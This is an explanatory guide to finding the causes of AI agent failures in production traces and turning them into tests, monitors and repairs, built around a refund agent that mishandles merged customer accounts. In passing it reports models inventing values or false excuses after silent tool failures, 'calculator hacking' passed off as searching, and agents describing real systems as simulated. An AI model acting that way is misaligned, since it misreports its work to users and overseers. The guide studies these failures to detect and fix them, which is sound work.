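Husain and Shankar, and also Jarmak, suggest starting with about 100 traces. This is good advice for a first review, because a random sample of 100 runs has at least a 95% chance of including any particular kind of failure that affects 3% of runs or more, and a team would usually want to fix those failures first.

A random sample of 100 runs is a poor place to stop, because it would probably miss the merged accounts and may contain too few failures to estimate how many kinds remain unseen. If 5% of runs fail, the sample will contain about five failures, and most of their kinds will probably have occurred only once. A new agent that fails 40% of the time would produce about 40 failures, enough for a rough estimate.

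The formulas in this section don't apply directly to a sample of traces that the team chose for variety. The team can read a varied sample to find new failures and a separate random sample to estimate how many kinds of failure it hasn't seen.

Continuing to review runs also helps. If the shop's staff read 100 random runs a week and recognised the problem when they saw it, they would find their first merged account after about 333 runs on average, in the fourth week. By then about 700 customers would have received the false reply.

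## How is the cause of an unexpected failure found?

Suppose a customer sends the shop her receipt for the kettle, so an engineer knows the agent was wrong to say she had no orders. Before fixing anything, the engineer needs to know which step of the run first went wrong, why it went wrong, and how the same failure could reach 30 customers a day without anyone noticing.

In the case of the merged accounts, the order lookup failed because it searched under an outdated customer number, and a success code hid the problem. An engineer who knew only which step failed might tell the agent to repeat any empty lookup, which would return the same empty list.

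### Defining the step that went wrong

Researchers call the search for this step failure attribution. Many of them use a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark. An agent's action in a failed run is a decisive error if the run succeeds when the earlier steps are kept, that action is replaced with a correct one, and the run continues from there. The earliest decisive error counts as the cause.

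In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one Who&When run, the labelled mistake was a web-browsing agent's failure. The coordinating agent got around it by switching to a file-reading agent, and the run became unrecoverable only later, with an invented file path.

The usual definition of a cause does not fit the merged accounts well. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers only the model's own actions as possible causes. By that rule, the cause would be the model's request to look up account 20417733, because a request for 58120946 would have worked, even though the model had never received the second number.

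In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs, examining the agent's environment as well as the agent. They divided each task into small steps and marked the first one that failed. For example, they split changing a flight booking into deciding whether the airline's rules allow the change and then making it, because each step can fail for different reasons. They then improved the tools and their outputs without changing the agent or its model, and average success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5%.

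Some runs have no single cause. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 runs from the Who&When benchmark and doubted the labelled cause of failure in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones, so low scores on this benchmark are partly due to doubtful labels.

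### Having a model read the whole trace

The simplest method is to give a language model the failed run and ask which step caused the failure. The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems, labeled by three experts. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o's scores on it, which were about as good as random guessing. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the dataset's automatically generated systems, and Jin and colleagues used both these and the systems that were not automatically generated.

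| Method | Exact step found, automatically generated systems | Exact step found, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45–50% | – |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

ReCast is a small network, trained on about 2,500 runs, that examines a language model's internal activations as the model processes each step, rather than reading the text directly. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't show which model reads traces better, because the two 2026 studies prepared the runs differently and Zhao and colleagues cut every step to 1,500 characters.

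Models have clearly improved since 2025, but they still miss the labelled step about half the time. Presentation can help. On the hand-built system, Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a short version of the annotators' guidance. (In that test, the model also received the correct answer to the task.)

TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, involves finding every error in a trace, not just the decisive one. It has 148 traces with 841 labelled errors, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). Ma and colleagues cite its original tests as evidence that even strong models with long context windows struggle to debug traces.

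For benchmarks that label one step per run as the error, Naagarajan and Streif recommend comparing each method's score with those of rules that always pick the first, middle or last step. These rules don't use the content of the run, but they can score well if most labelled errors are at one of those positions.

### Benchmarks with planted errors

Some methods score much higher, but some of those scores come from benchmarks with planted errors. ReCast found the step that caused the failure in 91.4% of its test runs from Who&When Pro, whose builders made agents fail by adding an instruction to the prompt at one step.

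Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planting an error in a run can leave clues to its location. In 311 benchmark runs of a text-game agent, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation picked the faulty one every time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, picked it 58.8% of the time. In 310 of the runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error because of how the benchmark's builders had resumed the run. Xu and Gao trained two models on the labels, and both scored nearly 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points.

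The ranking of methods can reverse when the errors are natural rather than planted. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both kinds, a classifier that saw only the current step found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The Who&When scores are therefore a better guide than the 91.4% for a team investigating a natural failure.

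### What the agent's own explanation is worth

Judges rely heavily on an agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao deleted it from the text-game runs, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 fell by 42 to 46 points. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made almost no difference to the two models they tried this on, so those models probably respond to its content more than its style.

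Reasoning that helps a judge find the faulty step may not reveal why the agent took it. In one benchmark run, the agent declared a book ready to be placed before it had found one. A judge could spot this error by comparing the agent's reasoning with an earlier step, without learning that the benchmark's builders had caused it by inserting an instruction. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, in which models described real systems as simulated, are another reason not to take agents' explanations of their actions at face value.

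An engineer can treat the model's reasoning as a hypothesis and test it. If a merged-account trace contains the sentence "the list is empty, so this customer has never bought anything", the engineer can change the second half to "but this customer describes a purchase" and have the model continue from there. If repeated runs still produce a reply that the customer has no orders, the original sentence probably had little effect on the reply.

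### Checking each step against explicit constraints

Barke and colleagues give the judge more to go on than the trace. Their system, AgentRx, works as follows:

1. It writes general constraints from the descriptions of the tools and from the company's policy, if there is one.
2. At each step, it adds constraints that follow from the task and from everything that has happened so far.
3. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a claim that must then be true. Code checks claims about numbers and fields, and a language model checks the rest.
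4. AgentRx lists every violation with its evidence. A judge reads the list alongside the run and picks the first violation that explains the failure. The judge can also overrule the list.

In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's result, and the count didn't match the agent's number.

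Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs, using GPT-5:

| Type of run | Exact step found by the judge alone | Exact step found with AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The right-hand column somewhat overstates performance because it shows the best of several settings for each type of run. For the cloud incidents, the best setting used only a checklist of failure categories, without constraint violations. Violations can also mislead the judge. In one web task, the coordinating agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, but AgentRx flagged a safety block much later in the run, and the judge identified that block as the cause. In its cheaper mode, the system costs about 18 cents a run, compared with 5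 cents for the judge alone. A person needs 20 to 24 minutes per run.

AgentRx might well find the faulty step in a merged-account run. The empty list would violate a constraint that the lookup result should include any purchase the customer describes, and writing that constraint requires no knowledge of mergers. But the judge could not determine from the run why the list was empty.

### Comparing failed runs with good ones

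To find out why, the engineers can look for something that the failed runs share and the good runs lack. Programmers have long done this with ordinary software, by checking which parts of the code run mostly in failing tests. One common measure is the Ochiai score:

score = failures with the feature / √(all failures × all runs with the feature)

The score is 1 if the feature appears in every failure and in no good run. It falls if the feature is missing from some failures or also appears in good runs.

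Suppose the shop's staff have confirmed that 30 replies were false by finding orders under the customers' names. The engineers compare those runs with 970 good ones, chosen to include many in which the customer really had no orders.

| Feature | Failures with it | Good runs with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looked up orders | 30 | 970 | 30 / √(30 × 1,000) = 0.17 |
| Empty lookup | 30 | 70 | 30 / √(30 × 100) = 0.55 |
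| Merged account | 30 | 2 | 30 / √(30 × 32) = 0.97 |

All three features appear in every failure, so the engineers can only tell them apart by looking at the good runs. In the two good runs with merged accounts, the customers may have given the number that the shop had kept. If the shop had never recorded mergers, the last row wouldn't exist, and the engineers would have only "empty lookup", which identifies the step where the failure occurred but not the reason.

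The method can still work when some labels are missing. If only 10 of the 30 customers complain and the engineers count the other 20 runs as good, the score for merged accounts falls to 0.56 and the score for empty lookups falls to 0.32, so merged accounts still rank higher. The scores depend on the sample, so they can be used to rank features within one comparison but not across comparisons.

Ge and colleagues adapted this approach to agents in FAMAS. The system reruns a failed task 20 times, uses a language model to reduce each log to a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and scores the actions that recur in failures. On Who&When, it identified the exact action in 29.35% of cases and the right agent in 57.61%. Its scoring formula considers how active each agent is and how often it repeats itself, which the plain Ochiai score does not. With the Ochiai score instead, FAMAS identified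 the action in 21.74% of cases.

FAMAS did best on the hand-built system, where it found the action that caused the failure in 41.4% of cases, more than the 33.3% ReCast achieved a year later. The comparison is rough because FAMAS used 20 extra runs. FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure.

Rerunning the same request wouldn't help with the merged accounts. The kettle customer would get the same false answer all 20 times, and every step that appeared in all of those runs would score 1. The comparison in the table works because it covers different customers.

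A high score is still only a correlation. People who have shopped there for ten years are more likely to have two accounts, so "customer for over ten years" might also get a high score. The engineers can test which of the two causes the failure by changing one, keeping the other the same, and running the agent again.

### Changing one step and running again

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, automates such experiments. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, has a model guess what went wrong in each, and turns the guess into an edit, such as a clearer instruction from the coordinating agent. It then restores the run to the moment before the suspected mistake, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It repeats this three times for each edit.

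The edited attempts succeeded 17.6% of the time on tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on a set of easier research tasks and 49.0% on maths problems. Ma and colleagues compared this with two methods in which a model criticises the completed run and then tries to improve the answer. Neither repaired any of 26 failed Who&When runs.

DoVer treats a guess as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. In one case it refuted a guess that an agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, and the agent did so, but the task still failed. The agent had also opened the file in the original run. Outside the maths problems, between 29% and 67% of the guesses remained inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. For example, one agent was told to jump to the bottom of a webpage but had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added that tool and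 improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three of these cases.

Rerunning an agent gives stronger evidence than reading its trace because it tests whether the failure would have happened under different conditions. A model that reads a trace can explain the failure convincingly even when it is wrong. Wu describes a similar mistake during the 60-day backup failure. The operators fixed a real fault in the ownership of some files, but the backups kept failing, which showed that this fault wasn't the cause.

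At the shop, two edits would be enough to find the cause. First, the engineer replaces the empty list in the recorded run with the customer's real orders and repeats only the final model call. If the agent approves the refund, it can apply the rules correctly and the fault lies in the lookup. Then the engineer repeats the lookup with customer number 58120946. If the kettle appears, the customer number used in the original lookup caused the empty list.

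When an edit fixes a failed run, the failure may still have had other causes. Telling the agent to search by name would also have produced the kettle, and Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same run.

### When a rerun misleads

An agent may do something different each time, so an edited run can succeed by luck. If the original request succeeds in 30% of reruns without any edit, there is a 22% chance that at least two of three reruns will succeed with a useless edit. The engineer should therefore also rerun the task several times without the edit. Merged accounts are easy to test because the unedited run fails almost every time, so even one success after an edit is strong evidence that the edit mattered.

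The world may also have changed since the failure. If a colleague has corrected the customer's record, the same request will succeed in December without any edit. The engineer can avoid this by giving the agent the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. But after an edit, the agent may make a call that the original run didn't make, and that call will have no recorded result. The agent then needs a copy of the database as it was on the day of the failure. Ma and colleagues couldn't resume runs from the published Who&When logs, which contained the agents' messages but not enough of the surrounding state, so they had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step.

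Some actions can't safely be repeated. Rerunning the refund agent could pay a customer twice, and rerunning an agent that deletes files could destroy more of them. Engineers can replace such tools with stand-ins that record the request and return a fake confirmation, though the agent may behave differently if the confirmation looks wrong. DoVer's tests covered web research and maths problems, where repeating a step usually does little harm, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well it would work on agents that move money.

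### What let the failure spread unseen

A rerun can show which step failed and why, but it can't show why nobody noticed for weeks. For this, Wu divides each incident into three parts. The trigger is the outside event that sets off the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever hides it until a person notices. In the merged accounts, they are:

- **Trigger:** the shop merged two accounts and moved the orders to one of the numbers.
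- **Amplifier:** the lookup kept searching under the other number, and the agent took every empty list as proof that the customer had no orders.
- **Concealer:** the lookup returned a success code whether the customer had no orders or it had searched in the wrong place, so no error count rose.

Wu also investigates why a failure began when it did. Often several conditions that were harmless on their own had occurred together for the first time. The shop's lookup may have worked for years, and merging accounts is ordinary for a shop, so neither would have looked like a fault to someone who checked it separately.

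Whatever hid the failure can also mislead the investigation. An engineer who repeated the lookup by hand under the old number would get an empty list and a success code, and might conclude that the customer was mistaken. When Wu's operators ruled out an explanation for the failing backups, they collected a new kind of data rather than changing code on a guess. The shop's engineer could likewise search for the customer by name or email address.

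According to Wu, every failure that recurred during the study had been given a repair that fixed only its trigger. If the shop only restored the kettle customer's old account, the next merger, or any other change that gave a customer a new number, would cause the same false reply.

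## How does a newly found failure become a test, a monitor or a repair?

Suppose that 30 days after the first mergers, the shop's engineers discover that the order lookup has been searching under outdated customer numbers. They could correct the lookup that afternoon, but an unknown number of customers would still be waiting for money, and a later change could cause the same failure again.

### Finding and repaying the customers

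Engineers can count how often the failure happened using the short records of all runs. They search the records for empty lookups on accounts with a value for "merged_into", and a program then checks whether each customer has orders under the number the shop kept. Suppose the search finds 930 runs. The customer had orders in 900 of them, and the agent's reply was correct in the other 30. The agent handled 300,000 requests in that time, so the failure affected 0.3% of them.

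From a 1% random sample, the shop might find nine affected runs, and the true total could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,700.

The shop should contact the affected customers before it finishes the repair. It should also judge each refund by the date of the original request, because some return deadlines will have passed. Until the repair is done, it can send every request from a merged account to a person, which takes about an hour of staff time a day. *AIR* (2026), a paper on automated incident response, similarly scores containment and recovery separately from preventing a repeat, and treats recovery as not applicable where the harm is irreversible.

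Companies can also compensate people without identifying who was affected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026. Afterwards, the company reset usage limits for all subscribers.

The engineers also need a name for this kind of failure. "Lookup under an outdated identifier" would be more useful than "merged-account bug" because it would cover a changed product code or an order number from an old system as well as another merger.

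### Where to make the repair

The shop could make the repair in several places:

| Place | Change | Effect on the 30 customers a day with merged accounts | Effect on the 270 a day with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The lookup reports the merger, or searches under the kept number itself | Correct answer | None |
| Harness | After an empty lookup, code checks the merger history and searches again | Correct answer | Slight delay |
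| Prompt | A sentence warns that an empty list may not mean "no orders" | The agent may ask for more details | The agent may ask the same questions needlessly |
| Model | The team trains it on corrected runs | Little, because the two kinds of run look the same | The agent may become more hesitant |
| Person | Staff check every "no orders" reply | Correct answer after a wait | The same wait |

The tool is the best place for the repair because it can distinguish the two groups of customers. A sentence about empty lists gives the model no information about the customer. If the lookup instead returns "account 20417733 was merged into 58120946", the model has an explanation and the account number to search next. The change also helps any other agent that uses the lookup.

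Agents also respond more reliably to explicit errors than to wrong results that look plausible. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. Instructing two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected didn't help. They detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

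However, a more specific prompt can work. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that didn't contain what the user had asked for. With an ordinary deployment prompt, the model never invented a value or a false excuse when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, the model invented one or the other in up to 45.3% of cases, depending on the type of failure, and in 8.1% of cases when the result was empty. They then required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED for any unusable result, including an empty one. The overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%.

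At the shop, that instruction would make the agent report a failed lookup to all 300 customers whose order list comes back empty, although 270 of them have no orders. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so Sethi and colleagues couldn't measure how often the instruction causes false reports of failure. They also suggest making the tool report its silent failures explicitly, but haven't tested this.

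A new line in the prompt can affect every run. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The change passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, the company removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

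If another company runs the lookup, the shop can make the repair in its own harness. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes code that checks each tool result against a set of expectations. When a result violates one, the code passes the original result to the model with a note naming the problem and the tools that might help. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), this raised the success rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models on ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools.

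Some tools can't report the failure. The order lookup can detect a merger because the shop's database records it, but *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect when it has missed the right document. A team would have to predict a miss from other signs, such as the scores of the documents the tool returned.

Even an explicit message works only if the model reads it and acts correctly. The shop should therefore make the lookup search under the kept number automatically and mention the merger in the result, so that the trace shows what happened.

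### Turning the trace into a test

The repaired lookup needs an ordinary software test, which requests the orders of a merged account and checks that the kettle is among them. This test is fast and needs no model. To check that the agent handles the result properly, the engineers can also turn the kettle customer's trace into a test of the whole run:

1. Freeze the customer's message, the date, the refund rules and the model's original request to the lookup.
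2. Run the new lookup on a small test database that contains both accounts and the merger, then let the model continue from the result.
3. Define the correct outcome, such as one refund in the database for the price of the kettle.
4. Replace personal data with invented data.
5. Add similar cases with different correct outcomes.

A test that freezes everything, including the lookup's result, can't distinguish the repaired code from the broken code, because it gives the agent the old empty list even after the repair.

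In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) recorded six small failures, including a refund whose amount came from the order number, and wrote a repair for each. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired code, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Tests that replayed every step from the recording detected none of the changes, while tests that ran the repaired tool live detected 51.

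Most of the undetected changes had no effect on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. None of the undetected changes let the original unsafe action through. All six agents used simulated models, so the experiment shows how the method works but doesn't test it with a real model, whose answers vary.

The outcome in step 3 should usually describe what the agent achieves, not the steps it takes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that agents often find valid approaches the test's author didn't expect. It also recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a worked solution to prove the test can be passed. The grading can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers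 fixed such problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

Removing personal data can break the test. If the software replaces both customer numbers with the same placeholder, the test can no longer detect the merger. Each number needs its own placeholder, used consistently throughout the test.

The similar cases are necessary because one recording tests only one input. The shop could add an account that it has merged twice, a customer who gives the kept number, and a merged account with no orders under either number. In the last case, the agent should still say that there are no orders. Anthropic recommends testing both when an agent should do something and when it shouldn't. Otherwise, the shop could end up with an agent that treats every empty list as an error.

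Each test should also run several times, because the model's answers vary. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of passing three runs in a row.

### When the agent takes a different path

Suppose next year's version of the agent starts by searching for the customer's email address, and the recorded trace has no result for that call. Chawla and Koul's tool raises an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls to a frozen step than in the recorded run, so the team knows to record the run again. It doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order.

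A team can still give the recorded tool results to a new model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes doing this for 50 past investigations at a time, to measure how often the old and new models reach the same verdict. This is cheap, but it tests only how the new model interprets evidence that the old one collected. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes that stored traces are enough for several other kinds of test, but that detecting whether a new version is worse generally requires new runs.

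The alternative is to rebuild the situation and let the agent choose its own path. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents, using 129 tasks selected from 20,000 anonymised traces. AI agents used each task's trace to reconstruct the user's original files and software, filling gaps by inference or from public sources. The researchers checked the reconstructions by repeating the original tool calls and comparing the new outputs with the recorded ones. The average similarity score was 0.9175 out of 1.

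That score covers only calls the original agent made. A new agent might open a file that the first one never read, and the reconstructed version of that file could be wrong. For the refund agent, a test database with a few complete customer accounts would be simpler and more reliable.

### Replaying production traffic before a release

A test built from one failure won't catch a different failure that the repair introduces. To look for new failures, a team can run the new version on a large sample of past requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this with new models. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying information and the old model's last response, and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic audit searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate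 how common the known kinds will be. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check its predictions.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering 20 categories of bad behaviour (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Its estimates of how often each behaviour occurred were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, was correct in 7.

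In the main test on GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than simply assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. That assumption worked about as well because many rates barely changed.

The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the live system, not to changes in what users asked.

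Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find a new kind of failure. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers detected it when they later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, so it doesn't show how often the method would catch other unexpected failures.

For coding agents, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate tool results instead of calling live tools. In a test on about 120,000 internal runs, a third model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original trace, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to other services raised that to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The original trace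 helps less when the new model's actions differ greatly from those in the trace.

The shop should be careful with simulated results, because if a new version of the agent searched by name, the simulator would have to guess whether the customer had orders, and the test result would depend on that guess. Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

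### Releasing the repair

Teams often release a change to a small share of traffic first. If the shop sends 5% of requests to the repaired version, only one or two merged accounts a day will reach it, or perhaps 15 in ten days. Even if the repaired version handles all 15 correctly, its true failure rate on merged accounts could still be as high as 18%.

The shop can learn much more by running the old and new lookups side by side on all 10,000 daily requests and comparing the results, while staff continue to handle merged accounts. The results should differ for about 30 customers, all with merged accounts. Any other difference is probably a mistake in the repair. The gradual release is still useful for checking how the agent behaves with the new results.

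After the release, the shop needs a monitor for this failure. It could raise an alert whenever the agent tells someone they have no orders but a separate search under the kept number finds some.

The engineers should also rerun the tests on a schedule, because a model provider's update can change how an agent plans and uses tools even when its own team has changed nothing. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, for which they interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed another 80. Course material from Anthropic recommends running tests on a schedule and after any configuration change, and having the team responsible for each production incident add a test for it.

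### From a single fix to an automatic scanner

Correcting one lookup doesn't protect the shop's other tools. The tool for changing a delivery address might use outdated customer numbers too. Wu describes three steps by which a team can extend a lesson beyond the place where it first appeared:

1. Fix the individual fault.
2. Write a general rule that covers similar faults.
3. Write a scanner, a program that checks all the code for violations of the rule.

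In Wu's personal assistant, one script used a software library without loading it, and the operators fixed that script. Two days later, an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. A guard caught the resulting errors and let the scripts continue without their new checks, so the ordinary tests still passed.

By the end of the study, Wu had written 23 general rules and 14 scanners. No failure recurred after its rule had a scanner, and every failure that recurred had received only a single fix. This is encouraging, but the study covered about eight weeks, so some scanners had little time to fail. The failures that are easiest to write scanners for may also be less likely to recur anyway.

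The shop could require every tool to convert a customer number to the current one before using it. A scanner could find every tool that accepts a customer number, call it with a merged test account, and report any that return nothing. It might find the same fault in the delivery tool before a customer does.

### Proving that a check works

A check that never raises an alarm may be broken, or there may have been nothing to detect. Wu therefore requires "sabotage validation" for each new check, in which someone creates the problem the check should detect, confirms that the alarm goes off, and then undoes the damage.

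This practice exposed 67 checks that had done nothing for months. The program that ran them looked for their code under the wrong field name in a configuration file, so it ran empty code for each one, found no errors, and reported that every check had passed. Wu discovered this only when a new check still passed after deliberate sabotage.

In a separate fault, the system's summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it reported that all was well when many checks hadn't finished.

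Jarmak similarly separates whether a check ran on the right version from whether its verdict distinguishes good work from bad. To test both, the shop's engineers can restore the old lookup in a test copy and see whether the new tests fail. They can also send a request from an invented merged customer through the live monitor, as long as they label it to keep it out of the real statistics.

A real past fault can serve the same purpose. In March 2026, Anthropic released a bug that made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got through human and automatic code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic later reran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code, along with the related code needed for context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

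### The costs of tests, alerts and protections

If the team adds tests after every incident and never removes any, the test suite becomes slow and hard to interpret. If it has 300 tests and a healthy agent passes each one 99% of the time, all 300 will pass in only about 5% of runs. Engineers will get used to seeing failures and may ignore a real one. They should rerun a failed test before treating the failure as a fault, and remove tests that duplicate others or cover discontinued features.

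A collection of past failures also doesn't represent current use. The merged accounts might supply 5 of the shop's 300 tests (1.7%) but only 0.3% of its requests, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how often customers get the right answer. Lyu and colleagues report that tests can become the standard for judging an agent simply because they exist. To keep up with changing use, Shi and colleagues designed their system to select new tasks periodically from recent traffic. The shop could do the same for a general test set, while keeping a smaller set of tests for past failures that must not return.

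Responding to alerts takes attention. When a component of Wu's assistant ran without its filter for five days, it logged the problem, but nobody noticed. The shop should give each alert an owner and state what that person needs to do. For a merged account, the alert should include both customer numbers and the missing orders, so the owner can pay the refund without investigating again.

New protections can also fail. Someone had written a job but nobody had scheduled it, so it never ran. Wu then built a program to keep the scheduler's list of jobs in line with the official one. A fault in this program created duplicate entries three times before Wu stopped the program from making changes during audits. In another case, a helper meant to retry failed commands made about 20 scripts stop partway through without warning.

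The shop's repair likewise depends on the merger history, so the tests should cover two problems with that history. If it is unavailable, the lookup must return an error, because an empty list would recreate the original failure. If someone enters two accounts as merged into each other, the lookup could switch between them forever.

Wu now tries to remove an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one. Incidents became less frequent in the five weeks after this rule took effect, but Wu cautions that other changes could be the reason. By the same reasoning, the shop should remove its temporary handover to staff once it trusts the repair.

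### Incident reports and sharing the lesson

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reporting doesn't provide enough information to understand failures by agents. They identify three kinds of useful information: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. They also recommend what companies should include in the report and what they should keep for investigators who ask. Wu would add how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it.

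The shop could report that the agent gave 900 false replies over 30 days, that a customer with a receipt exposed the problem, and that the lookup returned a success code each time. Its report should also include the software versions, the cause, the repair and the search that found the affected runs. Another company could adapt that search to its own records without seeing the shop's customer data.

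*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk. Someone has to work out what caused each incident and look for patterns across incidents, and research on how to do this for AI is still at an early stage. But a specific disclosure can lead to quick action even without a formal system. One from OpenAI, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its old cybersecurity tests.

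The shop should at least send its report to the company that supplies its customer database, because other shops that use the same software to merge accounts may well have the same failure.

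## Can agents be improved automatically from their own production traces?

In the repairs described so far, a person recognised the failure and decided what to change. Researchers have built programs that do both. They read an agent's traces, make a change, and keep it if a score rises. Cursor, which makes a code editor, goes further and retrains its models on live use. These programs need something to mark each run as a success or a failure. Nothing marks the refund agent's merged-account runs as failures, so a program could learn from them that the false answer was correct.

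### Stored notes

An early method, Reflexion (2023), had an agent reflect in words on its failures and use those reflections in later attempts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a successor called ACE, which keeps a "playbook" of short notes for the model to read before each task:

1. The agent attempts a task and reports which notes helped or misled it.
2. A second model call, the Reflector, reads the trace and extracts lessons from what worked and what failed.
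3. A third, the Curator, turns the lessons into new notes or corrections.
4. Ordinary code merges them into the playbook, updates each note's count of helpful and harmful uses, and removes near-duplicates.

The last step avoids having a model rewrite the whole playbook. In a test of an earlier method, a model rewriting 18,282 tokens of notes cut them to 122. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes.

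On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, ACE raised an agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector had access to the correct answers, and to 57.2% when it didn't. ACE did well without the answers because the Reflector still had feedback on whether the agent's code had run. In a test of labelling terms in financial documents, which gave no such feedback, notes written during use raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers but lowered it to 67.3% without them.

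### Prompts and harness code

*GEPA* (2025) describes a method for improving prompts. The method runs the agent on some tasks, has a model read the traces and explain what went wrong, and revises the prompt based on that explanation. It then tests the new prompt and repeats. It keeps several good prompts at a time, so the search is less likely to get stuck on one. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a common form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely.

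Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, have a coding agent rewrite the harness itself:

1. The coding agent searches a folder that holds the code, scores and traces of every earlier version.
2. It writes a new version.
3. Other software runs that version on a set of tasks and scores it.
4. The new code, scores and traces go into the folder, and the loop repeats.

A typical search tries about 60 versions of the harness. The researchers then test the best ones on tasks not used in the search. On three text classification tasks, the resulting harness averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for ACE.

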